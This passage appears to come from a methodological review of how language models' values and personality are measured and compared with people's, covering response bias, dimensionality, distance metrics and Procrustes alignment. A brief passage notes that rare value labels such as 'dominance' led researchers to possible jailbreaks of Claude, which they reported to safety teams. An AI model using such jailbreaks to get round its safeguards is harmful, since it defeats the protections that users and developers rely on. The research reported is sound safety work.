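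Those results might have reflected the personas or the weakness of early models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, make both explanations less likely. They tested 244 models from 49 families, after rewriting the questionnaire items to suit language models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. This may be because the models were mostly sorting statements into desirable and undesirable. In line with this, instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than the base models they came from.

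Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. A ranking of models by how close their scores are to people's would therefore depend on very small differences, and even a modest response bias could change the order.

Value questionnaires may carry over from people to models better than personality questionnaires do. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Rozen and colleagues in which models' answers reproduced the Schwartz circle, though only with certain prompts. That would be evidence of configural invariance, but a distance-based alignment score would also need loadings and intercepts to match between people and models.

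### Consistent answers can still be invalid

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly its items correlate, with 0.7 as a common minimum. In the 2023 study, alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, even though the models' answers did not fit the five-trait structure. Response bias can produce a high alpha without that structure when all the items are worded in the same direction.

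Meyer and colleagues tested this idea on 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reversed items. The correlation between that proportion and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models but only −0.41 for people. Models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, and negative on balanced scales, where about half the items are reversed. A high alpha for a model is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the scale is balanced.

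Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark also shows how a stable ranking can mislead. Twenty models chose between two courses of action in 224 short scenarios, and each model's score was the share of its choices that expressed, for instance, secular rather than sacred values. The models' rank order held up well when the topic, role, language or sampling temperature (how random the answers are) changed, even though scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But the order of the options stayed fixed, and the answer that counted toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where an automatic check could identify it. A model that preferred second options regardless of content would therefore score high in every condition. A pilot study found no large order effects, but Didenko and colleagues say its details are lost, and they plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

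Other studies have found that models' answers aren't stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, varying whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format can therefore be enough to move a model from near one country's average to near another's. This doesn't prove that models are less stable than a typical person, because country averages vary less than individuals do and nobody tested people with the same variations.

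Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to take a side, its answers produced a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time. The neutral answer may not reflect the model's values, since training may have taught it to avoid such comparisons, and a forced choice can reveal a weak preference that a neutral option hides. The two formats may measure different things, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

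### Who are the respondents?

Testing for measurement invariance requires many respondents who differ in the trait, because a factor loading describes how answers change as the trait changes. It is obvious who the respondents are in a study of people, but not in a study of models.

Meyer and colleagues count each model as one respondent, which suits their interest in how deployed models differ. But models aren't as independent as randomly chosen people, since many share training data or descend from the same base model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors in answers to 240 items written for language models, and the same factors reappeared in a second set of runs. One factor, verbosity, however, depended on OpenAI's four models more than a human trait would probably depend on any four people. Removing those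 models cut the similarity between the old and new versions of the factor to 0.611, where 1 is a perfect match.

Researchers can instead treat repeated answers from one model as a population. Sühr and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found too little variation for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. More variation might not have helped, because differences between repeated answers from the same model are probably closer to error than to differences in values.

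Giving a model different personas produces plenty of variation in its answers. But if its answers as a hiker, an accountant and a nun form five clean factors, that is better evidence of what it has learned about people than of the traits it has when it answers without a persona.

An alignment score usually concerns a single model, which makes the problem worse. A researcher can't estimate loadings and intercepts from one respondent, so they have to take them from a larger group and assume that the model belongs to it. Sühr and colleagues' position paper lists the choice of population among the open problems that researchers must solve before building proper tests for AI.

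### Realistic questions and free text

One response to these problems is to replace the questions. *Value Portrait* (2025) uses 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. The respondent rates how similar each reply is to their own thoughts. To find out which values the replies reflect, the researchers had 46 people rate them and complete a Schwartz questionnaire. They linked a reply to a value if its ratings correlated above 0.3 with people's scores for that value. Of the 520 replies, 284 were linked to at least one value.

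*Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Value Portrait, which the same team built, with standard questionnaires on ten models. A model's scores on Value Portrait and on the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire differed by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. The two questionnaires ranked the values very similarly for some models (a rank correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4o) but showed no agreement for others (−0.08 for GPT-4.1 Nano). For models like GPT-4.1 Nano, an alignment score would depend heavily on which questionnaire the researcher used.

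Models also identified the value behind 89% of the items on the standard 40-item questionnaire, against 20% for Value Portrait. Their answers to items about the same value were about twice as strongly correlated on the questionnaire as on Value Portrait. Choi and colleagues suspect that models recognise the value and give the expected answer. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) makes this more plausible, because it found that most of the models it examined had already learned widely used inventories, including Schwartz's. But the lower consistency on Value Portrait could also mean that its items are poorer measures of each value. With only 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 is barely significant, and about a hundred of the 5,200 possible links between replies and values would reach 0.3 by chance.

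Realistic questions resemble what users ask, and they reduce the chance that a model is reciting answers to a familiar test. They don't establish invariance, because the links between replies and values come from people and may not hold for models. They also don't remove response bias, because the instrument counts only positive correlations and so has no reverse-keyed items. When Choi and colleagues told models to play heroes such as Gandhi and villains such as Darth Vader, the heroes scored higher on all ten values, including power. They conclude that the models couldn't carry their personas into realistic situations, but the same pattern would appear if the heroes agreed more with every piece of advice.

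Another response is to avoid ratings. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has people and models sort the same 140 statements into a fixed distribution, so neither can agree with everything. Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method by Ye and colleagues, drops the questionnaire. According to *STONIC* (2026), the method first extracts value-related perceptions from a text, then judges which values each one relates to and whether it supports or opposes them. Researchers can apply it to ordinary conversations, which have no rating scale to misuse or test items to recognise.

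Measuring values from free text moves the measurement problem to the software that reads the text. If the software scores a model's careful, polite style as benevolence, a model and a person with the same values will get different scores, which is again a difference in intercepts. People and models also need to write about the same things for the comparison to be fair, because a conversation about tax, for example, gives little chance to express hedonism. Choi and colleagues avoided free-text methods because they considered them insufficiently validated.

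Free text and questionnaires can also produce almost unrelated value profiles. In *STONIC*, Didenko and colleagues report a median rank correlation of just 0.04 between a model's profile on the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and its profile from free-text responses. The low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. Both could be poor, or the models may have no single set of values that appears in both settings, in which case a more accurate questionnaire wouldn't help.

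## How many dimensions does a value space need?

The number of values a researcher measures can change which model scores best, even if the instrument works equally well for people and models. Suppose a researcher compares two models with a person on tradition and care. Model P differs from the person by 2 points on tradition and agrees on care. Model Q agrees on tradition and differs by 3 points on care. P's Euclidean distance from the person is 2 and Q's is 3, so P is closer. The researcher then replaces the question about tradition with four that mean nearly the same thing. P differs by 2 points on each of them, so its distance becomes $\sqrt{4\times 2^2}=4$. Q's distance is still 3, so Q is now closer, although the values of the person and both models are the same as before.

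Averaging the squared gaps instead of adding them gives the same reversal, because four of the five gaps still concern tradition. Switching between standard lists can also change which model is closer. Universalism is one of Schwartz's ten basic values but accounts for three of his refined 19. A model that is one point off on everything to do with universalism has a distance of 1 on the short list and 1.73 on the long one. A model that is 1.5 points off on hedonism, which is a single value on both lists, has a distance of 1.5 on each.

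### From two axes to 3,302 labels

The spaces in use differ enormously in size:

| Space | Dimensions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural map | 2 | Countries' average answers to ten survey questions |
| Moral foundations | 5 or 6 | A theory of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty |
| Schwartz's values | 10 or 19 | A theory of human motivation, tested with questionnaires |
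| Value labels | 3,302 | Descriptions of what an AI assistant expressed in conversation |

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* lists the ten questions behind the cultural map, on topics ranging from happiness and national pride to abortion. Principal component analysis reduces the ten questions to two axes. It finds the direction in which the countries differ most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the map from 88 countries' average answers before placing any models on it.

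The longest list of values comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), which used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to name the values that Claude had expressed in 308,210 conversations with users. The paper grouped the resulting 3,307 labels into 266 clusters, those into 26, and those into five. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) used pairs of these labels to generate requests in which a model has to favour one value over another. It compared twelve models and reported their differences in terms of the 26 clusters.

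In an Alignment Forum post, a researcher named Tim used 43,960 of the requests to rank 3,302 labels for each model. He treated each request as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system used in chess. The rankings correctly predicted 62.4% of unseen contests for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. They are therefore informative, but each label appears in only about 27 contests. When Tim had a language model merge labels with very similar meanings, 2,940 remained, so a distance over the full list would count some values more than once.

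*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses four value systems, with 27 dimensions in total, rather than a single space. Its website scores 33 models in these systems. By default, a model's score in a system is the average over all of that system's dimensions, but users can choose which ones count.

### Estimating the number of dimensions

Researchers usually estimate dimensionality from correlations. If people who agree with one tradition item nearly always agree with the other three, the four items contain little more information than one. Principal component analysis gives each direction an eigenvalue, which is the variance along that direction. Each standardised item has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of items. If the four tradition items all correlate at 0.9 and the care item is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1,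 so the five items contain about two dimensions.

With real data the cutoff is less obvious. Kaiser's rule keeps every eigenvalue above 1. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the bend where they level off. Horn's parallel analysis compares them with chance:

1. Shuffle the answers to each item among the respondents, separately for each item. This keeps the answers but destroys the correlations.
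2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat many times.
3. Keep the first dimension if its real eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the largest shuffled ones.
4. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second-largest shuffled ones, and continue until a dimension fails.

Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, report that parallel analysis did well in earlier comparisons and that when it errs, it mostly keeps too many dimensions. It can also miss some, because one very strong factor raises the threshold for the rest. Among language models, a general tendency to agree could be such a factor and hide smaller differences in values.

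The rules can give very different numbers of factors. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), which analyses measurements of computer code, parallel analysis suggests 21 factors, Kaiser's rule suggests five, and the scree plot suggests anything from two to seven. For the questionnaire written for language models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but the author kept five after weighing fit, replicability and ease of interpretation.

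Small samples also limit how many dimensions a study can identify. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the test scores of four recent models. This passes Kaiser's rule, but he notes that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. A set of $n$ respondents can differ in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so the twelve models in the stress-testing study can differ in at most eleven, however many labels researchers use to describe them.

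The estimate also depends on which questions the researcher wrote. Care has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in the example, so chance would determine whether Kaiser's rule keeps it. Parallel analysis would probably drop it, because the second-largest eigenvalue of five shuffled items is usually a little above 1. Adding a second, similar question about care would raise its eigenvalue enough for care to be kept. Factor analysis, which Lokhorst suggested for finding out which moral principles matter, would have the same weakness.

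### Differences that a human space leaves out

Suppose that countries where God is important also tend to respect authority, and that the cultural map combines the two questions into one axis. If a model rates the importance of God 2 points higher than a country does and respect for authority 2 points lower, the two share the same point on the map, although their answers are 2.83 apart. An analysis of countries gives no reason to keep the axis that would show this gap, because countries hardly differ along it.

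Models seem to differ from people in ways that human value lists cover poorly. Huang and colleagues found that practical and epistemic values, such as thoroughness and accuracy, made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. Few of the human frameworks they examined included epistemic values. The large share of these values in Claude's responses partly reflects an assistant's job, since a person answering the same requests would also often express thoroughness.

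One response is to run the analysis on models, as *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does with answers to questions about moral foundations. The first axis mostly reflects loyalty, and the second contrasts sanctity with fairness and liberty. But because the questions were written for people, this approach can only recombine human dimensions and can't find a value that the questions don't cover.

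### A value system built from language models

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead started from value-laden text that models had written. They broke most of it into short statements, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one. A language model named the values behind each statement. Removing near-duplicates and lower-priority labels reduced 1,183 values to 123.

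Ye and colleagues then paired 33 models with 21 prompts, one neutral and 20 that steer a model towards particular values, to create 693 "subjects". Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, and software scored the replies on all 123 values. The scree plot from a principal component analysis of the scores bends at the fifth or sixth component. They kept five because those factors were reliable, and dropped values that didn't fit clearly.

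| Factor | Values included | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness; low stability |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, prudence |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, achievement |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence, logic |

The factors' unequal sizes show how much double counting a long list of values can contain. When distance is measured over the separate values, a one-point gap on every value under social responsibility adds 43 to the squared distance, while the same gap on every value under rationality adds 4. When distance is measured over the five factors, the two gaps count equally.

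Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's ten values and his four higher-order groups. They tested how well each system fits the correlations among the 123 values, and how often a simple classifier could use each system's scores to identify the safer of two models, as measured by an established safety test.

| System | Comparative fit index (1 is perfect) | RMSEA (0 is perfect) | Accuracy on safety |
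|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |

The five factors do better on the first measure of fit and slightly worse on the second. None of the systems comes near the usual standard of 0.95 on the first measure. The comparison also favours the new system, which was fitted to half of these measurements and tested on the other half. Schwartz's values were not fitted to the measurements, because an embedding model assigned each of the 123 values to the Schwartz value closest in meaning.

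The safety result is promising but uncertain, because the ranges overlap. Part of the advantage over the ten values may come from having fewer dimensions. The paper lists safety scores for only 17 models, and a classifier that uses ten scores can easily fit noise in such a small sample. Schwartz's four groups also beat his ten values, as we would expect if having fewer dimensions helps.

The correlations may also partly reflect models acting out a role, because 20 of the 21 steering prompts were based on Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues reply that favouring one value doesn't determine how the others relate to each other. That is true of a single prompt, but correlations across subjects depend on which subjects the sample includes.

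### Placing people in a model's space

A model-native space could in principle include people. The scoring software reads free text, so researchers could ask people to respond to the same requests for advice and calculate their positions on the five factors from their answers. The risk is then reversed, because the space may lack dimensions on which people differ. For example, low tradition and low safety both count towards risk-taking. A devout person who enjoys danger and a non-religious person who avoids it could therefore end up at the same point, although they would want very different things from an assistant.

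When one space is fitted to people and models together, which seems fairer, the biggest difference between the groups may have little to do with priorities. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) analysed 47 people together with 50 average profiles from ten models. The two groups separated mainly because the models gave higher ratings overall, though both ranked the values in a similar order. Mean-centring each profile before fitting the space would remove that difference. Researchers could also keep every dimension that matters in either group and report the gap on each. The number of dimensions can depend on which people are studied, as in the Q-sort study, where 35 people's ways of sorting statements formed three factors.

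### Correcting for overlap

The simplest cure for double counting is to average near-identical items into one score before calculating any distance. This brings P back to a distance of 2, but someone has to decide which items belong together. Mahalanobis distance uses the data to decide:

$$D(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{g_k^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each item varies and how the items vary together. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th eigenvector, and $g_k$ is the gap between the two profiles in that direction. Each squared gap is divided by $\lambda_k$, so a gap counts for less where respondents differ a lot.

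In the example, P's whole gap of 4 lies along the direction that the tradition items share, which has an eigenvalue of 3.7, so P's distance becomes $4/\sqrt{3.7}=2.08$. Q's gap lies along care, which has an eigenvalue of 1, so Q's distance is still 3. P is closer than Q, as it was with one item per value.

The drawback is that the researcher must know the covariance matrix, which has 55 separate entries for ten values and about 5.5 million for 3,302 labels. If there are fewer respondents than items, the inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist without further assumptions.

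The matrix also has to suit the respondents. Suppose model R matches the person except that it rates one tradition item a point too high and another a point too low. R's Euclidean distance from the person is only 1.41, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4.47, more than P's or Q's, because people rarely answer two such similar items differently. This pattern would be striking in a person, but it may be noise in a model whose answers shift with small changes of wording.

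There are good reasons to doubt that people's covariances fit models. Even the sign of a covariance can be wrong, as it was for the reverse-keyed items in Meyer and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues report that their models often vary less than people do, and that most are further from their nearest country than any two countries are from each other. However, *Teaching Values to Machines* finds that models prompted to hold particular values closely reproduce the human correlations between values. People's covariances may therefore suit a model imitating people better than one answering without a persona.

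### Why distances become nearly equal

Large spaces have another problem, even when items don't overlap. A squared distance is a sum of squared gaps, one per dimension. If the gaps are random and independent, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $n$, but its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, because large and small gaps partly cancel. Distances therefore become more alike relative to their average as $n$ grows.

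When ratings are random and evenly spread, the standard deviation of the distance between two profiles is about 19% of the average distance with ten dimensions, 14% with 19, and 1% with 3,302. With 3,302 dimensions, the nearest and furthest of a dozen such profiles would be almost equally far from a person, so a little measurement error could reverse their order.

Real data escape this when their entries are correlated, because they then vary mainly in a few directions. Krakauer uses a standard formula for the effective number of dimensions:

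$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The effective dimensionality, $d_{\text{eff}}$, equals $n$ if the data vary equally in all directions and 1 if all the variation lies in one direction. It is 1.7 for the four tradition items and the care item. If the data are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance, relative to its average, is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, so it depends on the effective dimensionality rather than the number of columns. Distances also remain distinguishable when the data form well-separated clusters, since distances within a cluster are much shorter than distances between clusters.

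The value labels probably have somewhat fewer than $n$ effective dimensions. Tim found that Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, whereas unrelated rankings of thousands of independent labels would have a correlation of almost exactly zero. Learned embeddings such as UniVaR, a value space derived from models' answers, are worth checking in the same way. Mahalanobis distance, however, raises the effective number of dimensions back to $n$ by rescaling every direction to have the same variation.

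### Rare values

All these methods look for directions in which respondents vary, which need not be the directions that matter morally. If every person and every existing model rejects cruelty, ratings of cruelty don't vary and the analysis finds no dimension for it. A new model that approved of cruelty could then get an excellent score. Mahalanobis distance would tend to penalize that model heavily if the researcher kept an item on cruelty, because it gives differences more weight where people nearly all agree than where they are deeply divided. That might be reasonable for cruelty, but it would also play down a model's position on abortion.

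A value can also be easy to detect without being a main dimension. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that the moral foundations can be read from models' internal activations. But methods that look for the largest variation mostly detect whether a text is about morality.

In Huang and colleagues' data, helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations each. These rare labels would hardly affect an eigenvalue, but they led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which the researchers reported to Anthropic's safety teams. A developer who cares about such values has to give them their own entries and limits, because they would barely change an average over thousands of labels.

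## Should we compare how values relate instead of how highly they are rated?

Most of the scores described so far measure the gap between a person and a model on the same axes. Relational comparison instead tests whether the values that go together in people's answers also go together in a model's answers, however highly either rates them. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes the difference in Schwartz's terms. A value hierarchy is the relative importance of the values to an individual, while the value structure is the circle of compatible and conflicting motivations.

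People seem to share the structure of values more than they share a hierarchy. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann analyzed two representative surveys and found largely the same circular structure at every age, although priorities differed between age groups. If young and old share a structure, researchers can compare a model with it without deciding whose priorities the model should match. Comparing how values relate also tolerates some failures of measurement invariance. If a model rates security a point too high every time, the correlations between security and its other values stay the same.

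### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computer models. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that it describes each system by the distances between its responses to the same set of stimuli. Applied to values, it works like this:

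1. For each system, calculate the distance between every pair of values. With survey answers, this can be one minus the correlation across respondents, so two values are close if respondents who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly.
2. List the distances from both systems in the same order. Ten values give 45 pairs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists, usually from their rank order.
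4. Shuffle the value labels in one system many times to see how high a correlation chance would produce.

Comparing how values relate requires the two systems to have the same list of values, but not the same axes or units. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares this to asking whether São Paulo and Madison, Wisconsin, have similar layouts, which is a sensible question even though one city is far larger.

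### Laying one map over another

Procrustes alignment compares two maps instead of two lists. Its name comes from the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. A researcher first draws each system's values as points, for example by multidimensional scaling, and then fits one map to the other:

1. Move both maps so that their average positions coincide.
2. Resize them so that their points have the same total spread.
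3. Turn one map, flipping it over if that helps, until matching points are as close together as possible.
4. Add up the squared gaps that remain.

If $H$ and $M$ are the human and model maps after the first two steps, the Procrustes distance is

$$d_{\text{proc}}=\min_{s,R}\lVert H-sMR\rVert^2,\qquad R^{\top}R=I$$

where $R$ is a rotation or reflection and $s$ is a final adjustment of size. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 1, so researchers often report one minus the distance.

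Suppose that in people's value representation, benevolence is 3 units from security, security is 4 from power, and benevolence is 5 from power. The table compares the triangle formed by these distances with the triangles for three models.

| System | Benevolence–security | Security–power | Benevolence–power | Rank correlation with people | One minus Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
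| People | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

Model A's triangle has the same shape as the human one but is twice the size, a difference both methods ignore. Model B's three values lie on a straight line. The rank correlation is still perfect because the order of the distances hasn't changed, but Procrustes alignment detects the change in shape. In model C, security is closer to power than to benevolence, which reverses the human pattern. This halves the rank correlation but barely affects the Procrustes score, because the two triangles nearly coincide once one is flipped over.

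A Procrustes score also needs a chance baseline. Three points placed at random would score about 0.7 on average against the human triangle, so model B's 0.77 is only slightly better than chance. The random average falls to about 0.17 for ten values and 0.08 for 19, if the human map is roughly circular. Han and colleagues also report the fit for random directions and shuffled labels as baselines for their steering vectors.

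### Sorting 140 moral statements

*Beyond Value Benchmarks*, the Q-sort study mentioned earlier, applies both methods to moral priorities. Jingting Zheng and colleagues at Tianjin University asked 35 people to sort 140 statements by how far each was worth prioritising as a general moral principle. The nine columns, from +4 to −4, had to hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, making 240 sorts in total.

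Forced sorting makes low placements hard to interpret. Many people would endorse most of the statements, but 56 had to go below the neutral column. The instructions reserve the lowest column for "extremely unacceptable" principles, yet in the most common human viewpoint, that column includes the statement that it is unjust to pay two people very differently for the same work. The participants with this viewpoint probably had no objection to equal pay and gave other statements priority.

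To build the human reference, Zheng and colleagues correlated people's sorts with one another and ran a factor analysis that grouped people instead of statements. It produced three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (defined by 22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Each viewpoint has its own typical sort, so every statement gets three coordinates, one from each viewpoint. For example, the coordinates are −2, −4 and +3 for the statement that protecting people from physical harm is important even when it takes personal sacrifice.

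For each model, they ran a principal component analysis on its ten repeated sorts and used the top three components as the statements' coordinates. They then compared the human and model coordinates by Procrustes alignment and by the rank correlation between all 9,730 pairwise distances. Some of the results at temperature zero were:

| Model | Average correlation between its own sorts | Procrustes similarity | Rank correlation of distances |
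|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

The scores of 0.372 and 0.176 are the best in the study. Procrustes similarity here is the correlation between the aligned coordinates, so it has to be squared for a rough comparison with one minus the Procrustes distance, which turns 0.372 into 0.14. Unrelated sets of points would have a similarity of about 0.1 before squaring, because the alignment always finds the best fit. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 therefore score above chance but resemble people only weakly.

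Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B gave the same sort every time at both temperatures, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so at temperature zero. Without variation there are no components to calculate, so their scores are undefined rather than zero. Ten identical rankings of 140 statements are surprising at the higher temperature. The Qwen models may have simply returned the statements in the order they received them. The study's automatic checks wouldn't catch this, because they only look for missing, repeated or invalid entries.

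The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original one at only 0.099 at temperature zero and 0.302 at the higher temperature. They used only three runs per wording, which they say is too few to define a three-dimensional geometry. This is hard to reconcile with their report that geometry scores are "already fairly stable" with three runs.

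### Differences between people and differences between runs

The study's main weakness is that its two sets of coordinates measure different things. A statement's human coordinates are its positions in three viewpoints that people hold, so they reflect moral disagreement. Its model coordinates describe how its position shifts when one model repeats the task, which may be mostly noise.

If a model reproduced the Empathic Protection sort exactly on every run, it would agree perfectly with the largest group of people, but its score would be undefined. If a few statements then moved at random between runs, the model would get a score, but the score would be based on those random movements. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model organises values differently from people.

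The published figures fit this concern, because models that repeated their own sorts less consistently tended to have geometry that appeared more human. The rank correlation between the Procrustes score and the consistency of a model's sorts is −0.75 at temperature zero, across the nine models with a defined score, and −0.67 at the higher temperature, across ten models.

Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. This profile score had a median of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332. Its correlation with Procrustes similarity was −0.409, so models whose priorities were closer to people's tended to have a less human geometry. They conclude that geometry contains information that average profiles don't. But a negative correlation would also be unsurprising if the geometry came largely from unstable answers.

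The human reference also has limits. Leaving out any one participant hardly changed the first two viewpoints, but in the worst case the third correlated at only 0.751 with its original version. The participants came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 19 were under 25. Of the 140 statements, 42 concern one of Schwartz's 19 refined values, the welfare of all people, while none concern the values of stimulation, humility or control of resources.

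### Giving a model many personas

A fairer comparison would need model respondents who differ from one another roughly as people do, and personas can provide that variation. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others added names, demographic details or a short character sketch. The fifth, which they call value anchoring, told the model to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

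They calculated the correlations between the 19 values, used them to map the values, and fitted this map to one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring. Placing the 19 points at random would give an average misfit of about 0.92, so at worst the basic prompt did no better than chance.

Value anchoring works because a model prompted to prioritise one value also raises its ratings of neighbouring values on the Schwartz circle and lowers those of distant ones. Rozen and colleagues found this pattern in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The anchors came from all round the circle, so the combined answers formed a circle too. The prompts didn't tell the models how to rate the other values, so the result is good evidence that the models have learned which values usually go together. Without a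 persona, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first.

Rozen also co-authored *Teaching Values to Machines*, which extends the method to seven models and uses one minus the Procrustes distance as its score. Each prompt describes one of Schwartz's ten basic values in a sentence or two, and each model answers a 40-item questionnaire 100 times per prompt. The scores ranged from 71 to 88 out of 100, far above the 17 or so expected by chance. The paper calls them correlations, but under its formula they are closer to squared correlations.

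The scores also depend on how the researchers mix the personas. About 53% of people have no single dominant value. When the researchers used the model without a value prompt to represent this group, the average score was 82.8, compared with 79.4 when they mixed the ten personas equally. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score ranged from 72.4 to 80.3 depending on the mixture. The score therefore describes a simulated population that the researchers designed, and may not describe the assistant people actually use.

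### Evidence that relations matter

Comparing how values relate would still be useful if systems with human-like relations between values learned human values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then collected similarity judgements from a range of language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program.

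The program repeatedly chose an action and received the human rating as a reward. It used a method that predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. In the version they analysed mathematically, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}=k^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings already seen, $K$ the similarities among those actions, and $k$ their similarities to the new action. If a model treats stealing sweets as similar to buying them, the program will pass a good rating from one to the other.

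After learning from 25 actions, the program had to choose among the other 25. The more a model's similarities resembled people's, the better the program chose, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for morality. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the comparison used only similarities between old and new actions, which fits the mathematical prediction that errors in $k$ hurt performance more than errors in $K$. Results were also positive for eight of the nine other qualities tested, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because that varies so much from person to person.

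Wynn and colleagues call human-like similarity "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. In a control test where the reward was the length of each description, similarities based on length worked better than human ones, so human similarities help with human values in particular. The evidence is weaker for chatbots that chose actions directly, where the correlation between human-like similarity and average reward was only 0.1. These chatbots already made few immoral choices, so they had little room to improve.

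More recent work uses training to change the relations. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgements in two ways. Ordinary preference training made the models' stated judgements more accurate but barely changed the relations among actions in their internal activations, which had a correlation of about 0.05 with the human pattern. Training directly on the relations raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28.

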